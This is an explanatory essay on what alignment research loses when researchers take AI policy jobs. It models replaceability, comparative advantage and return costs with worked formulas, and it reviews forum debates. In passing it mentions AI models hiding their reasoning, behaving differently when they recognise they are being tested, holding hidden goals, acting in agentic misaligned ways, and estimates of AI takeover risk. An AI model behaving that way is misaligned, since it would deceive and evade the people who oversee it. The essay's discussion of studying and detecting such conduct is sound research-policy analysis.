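# The opportunity cost of moving alignment researchers into policy careers

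## What an alignment researcher gives up by taking a policy job

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers could also work in AI policy, in jobs that mainly produce advice, rules, standards or government decisions about AI. Governments, evaluation institutes and policy organisations want them because few other people can judge a developer's claim that a system is safe. When one of them takes a policy job, some research usually goes undone. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out, in this case the research the person would otherwise have done.

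Suppose a researcher at an AI company works on ways to detect when a language model is hiding its reasoning. She has a half-finished project and two junior colleagues who rely on her advice. A ministry offers her a post, either for two years or permanently. If she accepts, officials gain someone who can find the weak step in a technical safety report. Her project slows or stops, and her colleagues find another adviser or do without. If she returns to research after two years, she will have to catch up on the work done while she was away.

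An alignment researcher's daily work is much like that of other experimental computer scientists. Research scientists at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, choose a research direction, build and run experiments, then analyse and write up the results, according to its job notice *Research Scientist*. FAR.AI has a staff of 30 or more and, by its own count, has produced over 40 papers since it opened in July 2022. Besides papers, alignment teams produce training methods, monitoring tools and tests that other teams reuse.

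Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at non-profits, universities and a few government institutes. People already move among these employers. Josh Engels, for example, left a safety team at Google DeepMind for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). But the machine-learning researcher David Krueger remarks in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers believe they have to be inside a company to study the best models. The belief is only partly right, since some company employees report little more access than academics have. It still affects how people see a move to government, because they expect to lose access to the models when they leave.

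### How much research a policy job contains

What an alignment researcher gives up by taking a policy job depends on the job, because some allow far more research than others.

A legislative staffer does essentially no research. According to *Techies Wanted*, a guide to AI policy careers for people with technical training, staffers in the US Congress keep a member informed, develop expertise on the member's behalf and draft bills, and each usually covers several areas of law. An alignment researcher in such an office would apply what she already knows to AI, alongside other technology questions, without running experiments to learn more.

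Civil servants in ordinary departments are in much the same position. The American examples in *Techies Wanted* include the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. Technical knowledge matters there at particular moments, such as when officials decide how much computing power should bring a model under a rule. Between those moments the work is more general, and the guide warns that in most executive-branch roles much of the work would be unrelated to AI risk. A researcher who takes one of these jobs therefore gives up almost all of their research for an intermittent effect on policy.

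An alignment researcher who becomes an analyst at a policy organisation gives up less, because she still does research, though seldom alignment research. Analysts work at general think tanks such as RAND or at groups that focus on AI risk, such as GovAI. They write papers on questions such as whether thresholds of computing power are a good way to regulate AI. The overlap with alignment research is largest in technical AI governance, which includes designing tests for dangerous capabilities and hardware that reports how a customer uses a chip. A researcher who moves into that work gives up her own research agenda but still uses many of her skills.

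An alignment researcher who becomes an evaluation scientist at a government institute may give up very little. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department, and its staff do their own research. In mid-2026 it recruited for a team that studies whether tests of AI systems remain reliable when the systems can recognise that they are being tested. Geoffrey Irving, who came to the institute from Google DeepMind, advises the team. The advertisement, AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, resembles one for a company's alignment team. Recruits might build a benchmark for how well an overseer can follow a model's written reasoning, or search a model's internal workings for misalignment that its behaviour does not reveal. They may publish, and they get access to several companies' models before release, including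 records of the models' reasoning that the institute calls unique to it. A researcher who leaves a company for the institute might therefore gain access for this kind of study.

Unlike a company job, an AISI scientist's post may also involve reviewing a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) and explaining findings to officials. The post barely qualifies as a policy job if that term is strictly defined as a job whose main output is something other than research findings. Counting an AISI scientist and a congressional staffer equally as researchers "lost" to government will therefore overstate the loss to alignment.

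The research involved in an institute job also depends on the institute, and it can change after someone joins. The American counterpart of AISI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models for national-security risks and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its teams do real measurement science. They design new evaluation methods, test AI agents for security flaws and study how much AI raises productivity, and one team lists peer-reviewed papers among its products. The teams also write briefings and memos for officials.

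In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a centre that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A scientist who accepts a research post in government can therefore end up in a policy post, or go on doing research that her former colleagues never see. Unpublished work may still help the officials who read it, but it does little for the research field because nobody outside can build on it.

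Access to these posts is also uneven. CAISSI requires American citizenship, while AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. On 30 September 2026, CAISSI listed all six of its teams as not hiring, although one of them also takes researchers through a National Academies associateship programme. In late 2026, the government job that would require an American alignment researcher to give up the least research was therefore also one of the hardest to get.

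### Counting what the field loses

If a researcher would have spent two years developing a method for detecting hidden goals in a model, but advises a minister instead, the opportunity cost of her advice is that method. The opportunity cost is harder to state when other people could have done either job.

Counterfactual value is the difference a person makes in a job, compared with what would have happened without her. An adviser who persuades a minister to require safety tests adds little if the minister would have required them a month later anyway.

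Replaceability is the share of a person's output that the next-best available candidate would have produced in the same post. If the runner-up for a government job would have achieved 80 per cent as much, the person who got it is 80 per cent replaceable and adds the remaining 20 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the research post she left, but people who argue about career choice often consider only one of the two jobs, though a researcher may be just as hard to replace in both.

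The runner-up for a job is nearly always unknown. In one exception, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then gave the post to Chris Fall, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Even with both candidates known, nobody can say what the centre would have done under Burns.

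That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust confident figures for replaceability. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours did much to popularise the idea, using it to distinguish the good a person does directly from the good that would not have happened otherwise. Its later article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) calls the idea's importance highly uncertain. For policy jobs, *Techies Wanted* puts the technical bar for think-tank work fairly low, at roughly a computer science degree with a couple of courses in AI, which suggests that many people could do the job without any loss to alignment. But the same guide observes that many think tanks struggle to find good technical hires, and a large pool of qualified people does not help much if few of them apply.

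A person has a comparative advantage in a job if, relative to the other people available, she is better at it than at the alternative, whatever her absolute skill. A researcher who is better than her colleague at both experiments and policy briefings should stay in research if her lead is larger in experiments, and her colleague should take the policy job.

A researcher who takes a policy job temporarily also loses research output after she returns, while she rebuilds her skills, projects and standing. If she needs six months after a government post to learn the current tools and start a new project, she gives up those six months on top of her time away.

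### The cost to the person and the cost to the field

Much of what a researcher weighs in a job offer is personal, starting with pay. AISI makes most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, and it expected to fill the post described above at £85,000 to £95,000, plus a pension contribution worth about £12,800. Staff at AI companies often also hold equity that vests in stages, and they ordinarily forfeit any unvested part when they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. He was not moving into policy, but a colleague who left for a ministry at the same point could expect a similar loss.

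The social cost of a researcher's move is the research that nobody does because she left, and this is the cost at issue in the debate over whether alignment researchers should move into policy. The money she forgoes stays with her employer, so it is not a loss to alignment research. Her financial loss and the loss to research can differ greatly. A highly paid engineer on a large team may give up a large income while the team's work continues almost unchanged. A doctoral student on a small stipend might double her income by joining a government institute and leave behind a line of work that no one else was pursuing.

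Private cost matters indirectly because it affects who takes policy jobs. A job that requires giving up unvested equity will appeal more to people who have none, such as academics and recent graduates, than to senior company staff. Private cost can also become a social cost if the researcher would have donated the money. 80,000 Hours points out that donations can go to whichever cause is most pressing, so a researcher who funds other people's alignment work from a company salary could give up those donations as well as their own research.

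How much society loses also depends on the form of the move. A permanent move ends a person's research career, or at least leaves her with no post to return to. In a secondment, her employer lends her to another body for a fixed term and keeps a post open, so the field loses a few years of her work, plus the time she needs to get back into research. A part-time adviser keeps her research job and gives officials some hours a week or a month, which slows her project but avoids a break from research.

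Secondment is well established in both Britain and the United States. AISI's advertisement allows people to join on secondment. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some other organizations. Ben Buchanan, an academic who advised President Biden's White House on AI, defended the practice in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, saying that Biden and Trump had both used the law to hire AI experts.

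### Why nobody has measured the trade directly

A direct measurement would compare what researchers produce in policy with what they would have produced if they had stayed in research. The alignment field is small and few of its researchers have moved to policy, so one unusual career can skew any average.

Those few were not assigned at random, either. Measuring the effect of a move would require taking a group of researchers with government offers and randomly selecting who goes, but governments don't hire that way. Researchers choose whether to leave, and employers choose whom to recruit. A researcher whose project has stalled is more likely to accept an offer, so an estimate based on her earlier papers would overstate what the field has lost. Governments may also recruit the most accomplished researchers, in which case a comparison with the average colleague who stayed would understate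 the loss. These errors run in opposite directions, and it is impossible to tell from the careers alone which is larger. Researchers' beliefs also complicate the comparison. Engels left Google DeepMind because of the risks he saw in advanced AI, and someone that worried might have changed research plans even without leaving.

Studies of scientists usually measure output by counting papers, which works badly for alignment research. Transformer reports that the field moves too fast for peer review, and that the time it takes to write a paper puts off researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Paper counts also miss work that stays inside a company.

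Policy output is even harder to count. *Techies Wanted* describes an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning a model (adjusting it after its main training) takes only a small fraction of the computing power used to build it. After learning this, the policymaker apparently began to favour limits on the open release of certain models. This is a single, second-hand story, but if it is accurate, one conversation changed a policymaker's position on a major question, and no database would record it. Comparing that conversation with a paper on hidden reasoning would require estimating how much each reduces the risk from AI, and the field has no agreed way to do that.

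## A simple model of the gain and the loss

Suppose a government offers an alignment researcher a policy job for a fixed term. A year of her research is worth R, in whatever unit measures a reduction in the risk from AI, and a year of her policy work would be worth P in the same unit. Her replaceability is r in the research post and s in the policy job, so each year away costs the field (1 − r)R in research and adds (1 − s)P in policy. She stays for T years, and L is the research she loses while catching up after her return. The net gain from the move is:

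Net gain = T × [(1 − s)P − (1 − r)R] − L

The values in the examples below are all illustrative.

In this example, a researcher takes a two-year policy post. Her replacement in research would supply 30 per cent of her research output (r = 0.3), and the runner-up for the policy job would supply 60 per cent of her policy output (s = 0.6). When she returns to research, she starts at 70 per cent of her old rate and recovers evenly over a year. Her average shortfall in that year is 15 per cent, so L is 0.15R. Nobody makes up this shortfall, because she occupies the research post.

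Her policy work then adds 2 × 0.4P, or 0.8P. The research lost is 2 × 0.7R, or 1.4R, plus 0.15R after her return, for a total of 1.55R. The gain exceeds the loss only if P is greater than about 1.94R, meaning a year of her policy work must be worth nearly two years of her research.

If the runner-up for the policy job is almost as good as she is, and s is 0.9, her two years there add only 0.2P. The research lost is the same as before, so the threshold rises to 7.75R.

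A permanent move has no L. Every other term is proportional to T, so T cancels and the threshold becomes (1 − r)/(1 − s), which is 1.75R with the original values. This is a little lower than the threshold for a two-year move because the formula includes the loss from coming back but not the value of having the option to return.

### Which terms drive the result

For a temporary move, P/R must exceed [(1 − r) + L/(TR)] / (1 − s). The table gives this threshold for a two-year post with L = 0.15R.

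| Replaceability in research | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1.54 | 2.69 | 10.75 |
| r = 0.3 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 7.75 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.19 | 4.75 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.75 |

The quality of the runner-up for the policy job affects the threshold most, especially when the runner-up is good. With r at 0.3, raising s from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the threshold from 1.94R to 2.58R, but raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the threshold from 7.75R to 15.5R. A researcher who knows only that the runner-up is "nearly as good" therefore knows very little about whether to take the job.

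The research she loses while readjusting on her return, L, matters much less in this example. Doubling L to 0.3R raises the threshold only to about 2.13R. L matters more for short posts, because the loss is the same however long she was away. With L still at 0.15R, the threshold is 2.5R for a six-month post and 1.84R for a four-year one. L would become a major term if recovery were far slower than the example assumes, which would need to be checked against evidence on interrupted careers. If she lost a full year of research on returning, the threshold for two years away would be 3R. For part-time advice, L is close to zero and T becomes the working time she spends advising officials.

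### Estimating replaceability

The simplest way to estimate s is to imagine the runner-up doing the job. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2014) describes a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, she saves one extra life a week, and s is 0.9. MacAskill used the example to argue that many graduates would do more good by taking a high-paying job and donating much of their pay, since whoever would otherwise have taken that job would probably donate little.

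The figure of nine lives is only a supposition, and MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated, so the same reasoning is not enough to dismiss a government post just because it has a strong field of applicants. Elsewhere in the paper, he guesses that half the benefit of a charity job would happen anyway. In the two-year example, changing s from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 7.75R to 1.55R.

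In 2015, 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes presenting replaceability too simply, and worried that doing so had put people off jobs at good organisations. An employer that loses its first choice may leave the post empty. Employers also often report that hiring is hard, which suggests that the best candidate is often much better than the next. Even if half of what someone does would have happened without her, the other half can still be a lot of good.

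The programmer Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that some firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who meets their standard. A person who joins such a firm displaces nobody, so s is zero, and the threshold in the two-year example falls to 0.78R. A commenter, Paul, replied that firms can raise their standard as more good people enter an industry, so each new arrival eventually makes it a little harder for someone else to get in. His point probably applies to a government institute too, since it can hire everyone who meets its standard only until its budget runs out.

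Labour economics can help with the cases in between. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs are created when one more person joins a labour market. In the textbook model, the number is between zero and one and depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to a change in pay. The more strongly employers respond relative to workers, the more posts they create for newcomers and the fewer people the newcomers push into other industries. When the two respond equally, each newcomer adds half a job.

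The article puts the figure near 0 where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical schools, and below 0.5 in banking, where people can easily move to another industry. For charities it suggests between 0.5 and 1, because people who want to do charity work are reluctant to leave it. For very specialised organisations the figure may be close to 1. In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. These are informed guesses, and 80,000 Hours warns that economists know little about how particular industries respond.

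Policy jobs probably differ as widely. A fellowship with ten places will have ten fellows whether or not a given researcher applies, but an evaluation team that needs someone who can inspect a model's internal workings may leave the post empty if she doesn't. It also matters whether someone would replace her in the research post she leaves. A non-profit that has been trying to hire for a year will not replace her soon, so r is near zero, and the threshold in the example rises to 2.69R.

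Where the number of posts is fixed, how replaceable a hire is depends on the gap in ability between the two best candidates. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicant pools in a spreadsheet and found that the effect of a larger pool on this gap depends on how unequal people's abilities are. If ability follows a normal curve, as height roughly does, the gap shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normal, meaning that most people are ordinary and a few are many times better, the gap can widen as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional.

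That result concerns the difference in output between the two candidates, whereas s is a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. A log-normal curve comes from taking the exponential of a normal one. If the underlying normal curve has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.3 means that the runner-up produces about 74 per cent as much as the winner. So s is 0.74 even in a market with a few stars, and it rises slowly as the pool grows. The winner can still add more in a larger pool, because the gain is (1 − s)P and P also rises. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the value at which 80,000 Hours found that the difference in output neither grows nor shrinks, s is about 0.89. In the two-year example, the threshold is roughly 3R when s is 0.74 and 6.9R when s is 0.89.

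It is unclear which curve fits policy work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How much does performance differ between people* notes that a log-normal curve with a small spread is practically indistinguishable from a normal one, so calling ability log-normal doesn't show how much people differ unless the spread is also measured. Employers also misjudge candidates, which shrinks the gap between the person they choose and the person they reject. In 80,000 Hours' log-normal example, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. The last person to join a team of ten is therefore far easier to replace than someone who wins a single senior post.

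Differences in ability also affect r. 80,000 Hours suspects that output varies most in difficult creative work such as academic research, though it cautions that citation counts exaggerate the differences. If that suspicion is right, an outstanding researcher could be harder to replace in research than in most policy jobs, so she would need a higher P to justify leaving.

### The person who would otherwise have taken the job

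Suppose two people, A and B, are available for one research post and one policy post. The numbers are the value each would produce in a year.

| Person | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 |

The total is 14 with A in research and B in policy, and 8 if they swap jobs. A is better at both jobs, so a ministry comparing the two would be right to prefer her. But the ministry would gain 2 by getting A instead of B, while research would lose 8. The formula gives the same answer: (6 − 4) − (10 − 2) = −6, the difference between 8 and 14.

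In this case each person also ends up in the job where they score higher, but that doesn't always happen. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example in which Carlie would produce 2 in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 in research and 4 in outreach. If outreach had room for both, both should go there, for a total of 11. With only one post of each kind, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8, because the reverse would total 6. Dave then does research even though he is worse at it than at outreach, and worse at it than Carlie.

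Such an arrangement works only if people respond to one another's choices. If Dave takes the outreach post regardless, a second person there adds nothing, so Carlie should do research, where she adds 2. An alignment researcher who turns down a ministry post so that a less technical colleague can have it is likewise relying on that colleague to apply. Otherwise, the post may go to someone who knows nothing about AI.

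In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague named Matt faced a choice simple enough to make this way: each could run the organisation or take a well-paid job and help fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt would earn more, so Todd ran it, even though, leaving aside what Matt would do, Todd might have done more good by earning. Alignment researchers rarely know the other candidates, let alone what those candidates would do if rejected.

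The formula gives the two-person result because B fills whichever post A leaves. In most real cases, the runner-up for the policy job and the replacement in research are different people, and each has other work they could do. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* adds a term for this. If Amy takes a job that Bob would otherwise have taken, her impact is the value of the job, minus the part that would have happened anyway, plus the value of what Bob does instead.

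The extra term can reverse a decision. Suppose s is 0.9, r is 0.3 and P is 5R. Under the original formula, the move loses 0.2R a year before any return cost. But suppose the runner-up is also an alignment researcher who, if rejected, would go back to work worth 0.5R a year that nobody else would have done. The move then gains 0.3R a year, or 0.45R over two years after subtracting L. The same correction applies to the post she left, but there it counts against the move, because if her replacement abandons another alignment project to take over hers, the field loses that project.

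In the forum discussion *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, one commenter argues that a research assistant has no counterfactual impact if someone else would have done the job equally well. That is correct if the candidate who missed the job does nothing useful instead. In a small field whose members share the same aims, he would probably do other useful work, though 80,000 Hours expects his second choice to be worth less than the job he missed.

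The chain doesn't stop with the runner-up, who may take a post that a third person wanted. In the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the "Iteration Effect" and argues that a proper analysis has to follow every step. In practice, the researcher can usually ask a hiring manager what the runner-up would do next, but beyond that she is guessing, because the chain soon reaches people she has never heard of.

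### What the formula leaves out

P and R also depend on how many people already do each kind of work. People tend to take the most useful projects first, so people who join later add less. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says the first $10 million spent on alignment research probably achieves more than the $10 million that takes the total from $100 million to $110 million.

Because of these diminishing returns, an argument that justifies moving one researcher into policy may not justify moving thirty. Suppose the value of each activity grows with the square root of the number of people in it, and a field has 100 researchers and four policy specialists, all equally able. A fifth policy specialist would add about 4.7 times as much as the hundredth researcher. After 21 researchers had moved, the next one would add only about 1.8 times as much in policy as in research, which is below the 1.94 that the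 two-year example requires.

Research and policy can also make each other more valuable. A law requiring developers to test for hidden goals achieves little without a reliable test, and such a test achieves more if developers have to use it. 80,000 Hours models the extreme case by multiplying the two kinds of work, so the total is zero if either is missing. A field in that position should not put everyone into whichever activity looks best today.

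R should include the help a researcher gives her colleagues, which economists have tried to measure in other sciences. P should also include effects on colleagues, because an official who understands alignment can make the whole office better at judging technical claims.

A bigger omission is the value of being able to return to research. Suppose a researcher does not know whether a policy job will suit her. P is equally likely to be 4R or zero, and she will find out which within two years. With r at 0.3 and s at 0.6, moving gains 0.9R a year if the job goes well and loses 0.7R a year if it goes badly. If she can never return, the expected gain over ten years is 1R. If she can return to research after two bad years, losing 0.15R in the switch, the expected gain is about 3.7R. Being able to return is therefore worth more than two and a half years of her research, far more than the small difference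 between the thresholds for temporary and permanent moves.

MacAskill's general case for this kind of flexibility is that a person's view of which problems matter most is likely to change over a career, as new evidence and arguments appear. But 80,000 Hours argues that if everyone in a community keeps their options open, the community ends up with many generalists and few experts. A researcher who spends her evenings on papers so that she can return to a laboratory has less time to learn how her ministry drafts a regulation, and may be a worse adviser as a result. A guaranteed post to return to is better, because it gives her the same protection without taking up working time.

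The formula gives every year equal weight, but timing matters too. Suppose a ministry will settle its rules on AI testing within six months, and nothing the researcher does there afterwards will have any effect. If she stays for two years, her work in those six months has to be worth 7.75R at an annual rate to justify the move. If she leaves once the rules are settled, 2.5R is enough, even with the same return cost. Research has deadlines as well. A method for overseeing advanced AI systems is of little use if it arrives after developers have deployed them, so a researcher who expects deployment within two years might return to find no useful research left to do. A project three months from completion is a good reason to delay a move, because abandoning it could waste the work already done.

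Uncertainty about P and R matters less to someone who cares only about the average outcome. If P has a one in ten chance of being 30R and is otherwise zero, its expected value is 3R, which makes the two-year post worth taking on average. But the post would achieve nothing nine times out of ten, so a researcher who takes it will probably look mistaken afterwards.

She should be more careful about uncertainty in s. If s is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, she can put the average of 0.6 into the formula, and the threshold is still 1.94R. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 4.43R, which is wrong. But using the average of s also gives the wrong answer if P and s are correlated, as they may well be. In a job where an exceptional adviser can change a law, P is high and the runner-up would supply only a small part of it. If P is 6R when s is 0.3 and 2R when s is 0.9, the job adds 2.2R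 a year on average, but putting the averages of P and s into the formula gives only 1.6R.

### Whether research and policy can be compared at all

This arithmetic requires a single unit for both research and policy, and the field has not agreed on one, so a ratio such as 1.94 could reasonably be considered meaningless.

The usual reply is that anyone who chooses between the two jobs compares them implicitly. If a researcher accepts the values of r, s and L in the two-year example but turns down the policy post because she thinks she will do more good in research, she is implicitly judging that P is below 1.94R. Writing down the formula lets other people challenge that judgment.

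The reply is right about people who justify their choice by its effects, but it does not cover everyone. A researcher who stays because she does not want to move her family has made no judgement about P and R. Implicit comparisons can also be bad, so if a researcher behaves as if policy work were worth little, that is only weak evidence that it is.

To compare the two jobs in a common unit, 80,000 Hours suggests that the candidate ask each employer how large a yearly donation it would accept in place of hiring her. A research non-profit might answer $500,000 and a think tank $800,000. But a dollar may do much more good at one organisation than at the other. 80,000 Hours says the candidate has to adjust for this, and to do so she must already know how research compares with policy. The method also works poorly for government jobs, since an official cannot normally accept a donation in place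 of a hire.

The same question works much better for replaceability. If the think tank would accept $800,000 in place of the researcher and $480,000 in place of the runner-up, then s is 0.6 by the employer's own estimate, and nobody has had to compare research with policy. That estimate may be all she needs. Suppose she believes that a year of her policy work is worth between three and five years of her research, and cannot narrow the range further. If s is 0.6, the two-year post is worth taking even at the low end of that range, but if s is 0.9, it isn't worth taking even at the high end. She would therefore do better to ask about the other candidates than to keep refining her estimate of P.

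## Arguments over whether research or policy needs the next person more

People who argue about where the next person should go mostly argue about P and R, that is, whether a year of policy work now reduces the risk from AI more than a year of research does. They seldom ask who the runner-up is. Advocates on each side have made their case in forum posts, and many of the best objections are in the readers' comments.

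### Whether political will is the bottleneck

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by Charbel, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, makes a detailed case for policy. He argues that companies and governments already know of many measures that would reduce the risk from AI, but don't use them because most of the people who make AI policy don't believe in the danger. He warns readers to discount his view because CeSIA does the work he wants more of.

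Charbel sorts policymakers into four levels. At level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people consider AI a big problem, and at level 1 she is convinced that it could cause an existential catastrophe. At level 2 she actively pushes for safety. At level 3 she is a champion, who keeps pushing when it means giving something up or being isolated. By his count, 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over it, which puts them at level 0 or 1. He counts roughly three champions and mentions Senators Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders.

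The number of champions is Charbel's own judgement, and his trend line does not match his figures. It shows the number of members doubling about every five and a half months from "a handful" in early 2023, but growing from five to 40 by mid-2026 takes only three doublings, or roughly one a year. He also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in one. A reader who had a language model check each submission found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. Charbel replied that only about nine described a threat to humanity's existence. Awareness is low by either count, though not as low as his keyword search suggested.

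His evidence that known measures go unused comes from SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. The highest score was 35 per cent, for Anthropic, in ratings that Charbel dates to 2024. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59 per cent. Closing that 24-point gap would take no new research. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, because some may need research and others may need only well-known measures that no company has adopted.

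One commenter doubted that today's best practices would be enough. Charbel conceded that nobody knows how to align a system far more capable than people, and limited his claim to current and near-term systems. Another reader asked about systems that keep learning after release, and Charbel accepted that these would probably break many of today's tests. He told both that mandatory incident reporting and outside testing would show when existing methods start to fail. That is a good reason to want these requirements, but someone would then have to invent replacement methods.

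Charbel also cites Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in roughly today's world and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19 per cent. That is still an enormous reduction of about 26 percentage points, but it is the value of the whole world changing course, whereas P is the value of one more person. If a year of her policy work raised the chance of such an agreement by one in 10,000, it would cut the risk by about 0.0026 percentage points. There is no comparable figure for a year of her research.

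None of this shows that alignment researchers should be the ones to move into policy. Charbel complains that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would like one advocate per researcher, or even three. But the researchers he counts work on governance, so the field could reach his target without taking anyone from alignment research.

He does address technical researchers separately, telling them that politics can be learned and that people with technical backgrounds often do very well in advocacy groups, especially alongside colleagues who know the institutions. He also thinks the bar for advocacy is lower than people assume. If so, many other people can meet it, and an alignment researcher is easy to replace there. In his best example of what one person can do, a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of Canadian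 members of parliament and set off hearings on superintelligence. But the employee was following ControlAI's standard playbook, which does not obviously require experience in alignment research either.

It is also unclear whether policy lacks people or jobs. Charbel calls the opportunities abundant, but in the same post he complains that there are few jobs for people who carry out policy work and that a Washington advocacy group failed to get funding. If funding is the limit, a researcher who takes one of these jobs displaces another applicant.

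The commenter who doubted the best practices still suspected that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy if they are good enough at it, and Charbel agreed. Neither argued for moving the strongest researchers.

Some research also influences policymakers, which is the job Charbel wants done. He shows officials a paper on "agentic misalignment", which demonstrated that leading models could behave in dangerously misaligned ways, and says he now uses it in all his presentations. A researcher who produces a demonstration like that influences policymakers while staying in research, and R should include that effect.

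Charbel thinks officials change their minds when several independent people tell them the same thing. He expects one meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing, citing a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective forms of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. In the square-root example of the previous section, each new policy specialist adds less than the one before, but if Charbel is right, the third person to warn a minister may add more than the first. One researcher who moves alone would then achieve less than the average of several who move together.

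### Whether research or policy can backfire

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further and suggests that R may be negative. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The paper argues that when researchers show that a new safeguard is needed and no law requires it, cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. More capable companies attract more investment and have better models to help build the next ones, so a small lead grows. The reckless companies, which are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, therefore end up in front.

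On this view, the worst combination is strong research with weak policy, which the author thinks is the present situation. Weak research with weak policy is better, because the cautious companies stay competitive. Strong research with strong policy is best, because every company then has to meet the same standard. In the formula, a negative R would make leaving research a gain even if the researcher achieved nothing in policy.

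The author thinks the weakest premise is that caution slows companies down, and lists several ways it could be wrong. For instance, customers and investors may prefer safer companies, or research may make safety tests cheaper to run. The author also acknowledges that the leading companies had similar capabilities despite different safety standards, so the gap the post predicts had not yet opened.

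The argument also applies only to research that slows down whoever adopts it, such as a long series of tests before each release, and not to a cheap training method that makes a model more honest. Since the best outcome includes strong research, the author would ideally expand policy work without cutting research budgets. The advice that individual researchers consider switching therefore holds only if policy organisations can't find enough people elsewhere.

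*Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no AI company has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds substantially. This does little to settle a choice between research and policy, because the same is true of one more official. The post's more useful point is that a researcher who makes an important discovery may be under a binding agreement not to take it outside the company, which would lower R at AI companies.

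P can also be negative. According to Charbel, the policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty rules will lock in a bad approach. Charbel replies that they disagree mainly about the size of the danger. He argues that if the chance of a takeover is around 50%, the risk of doing nothing far exceeds the risk of a flawed law. He also recalls that when a 2022 post urged people to leave technical research and work on buying time, readers mostly concluded that most outreach would be done badly and backfire. This worry applies especially to researchers, who usually have no training in politics when they enter it.

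### Whether everything else depends on research

An Effective Altruism Forum post from before May 2023 argued the opposite. Its author was planning a career in AI governance but urged people early in their careers to try technical safety research for a few months. The author reasoned that people cannot tell whether they would be good at something until they try it, so they should start with whatever would do the most good if they excelled at it. The author put technical research first, arguing that other work on AI risk would help only if someone eventually solved the technical problem.

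A policy professional replied in the comments that the post showed research was neglected, but not that it was more neglected than policy. They roughly guessed that a newcomer would be about the 200th person in technical safety research but only the 25th in applied AI policy. They also doubted that technical depth helped much in most policy jobs. In more than three years of policy work, none of it on safety research, they had never needed to judge for themselves whether a piece of safety research was useful. If they had, they would have asked three to five people they trusted.

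The author answered that an official still has to work out whom to trust. But the author thought that people generally overrate the demand for technical staff in policy, and guessed that it may be easier to switch from research to policy than the reverse. The professional agreed that technical credentials sometimes help a policy career, if they are formal, such as a graduate degree in computer science. Three months of self-study would count for little, and might hurt if it left an odd gap in a CV.

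Both were thinking mainly of beginners. An established alignment researcher often has the degree already, and the exchange took place before Britain had an AI Security Institute to hire her. The point about switching matters more for her. If moving from research to policy really is easier than moving back, she can postpone a policy job without losing much, while someone who leaves research early may not be able to return. That favours staying for now, unless the policy opening is unusually good or about to close.

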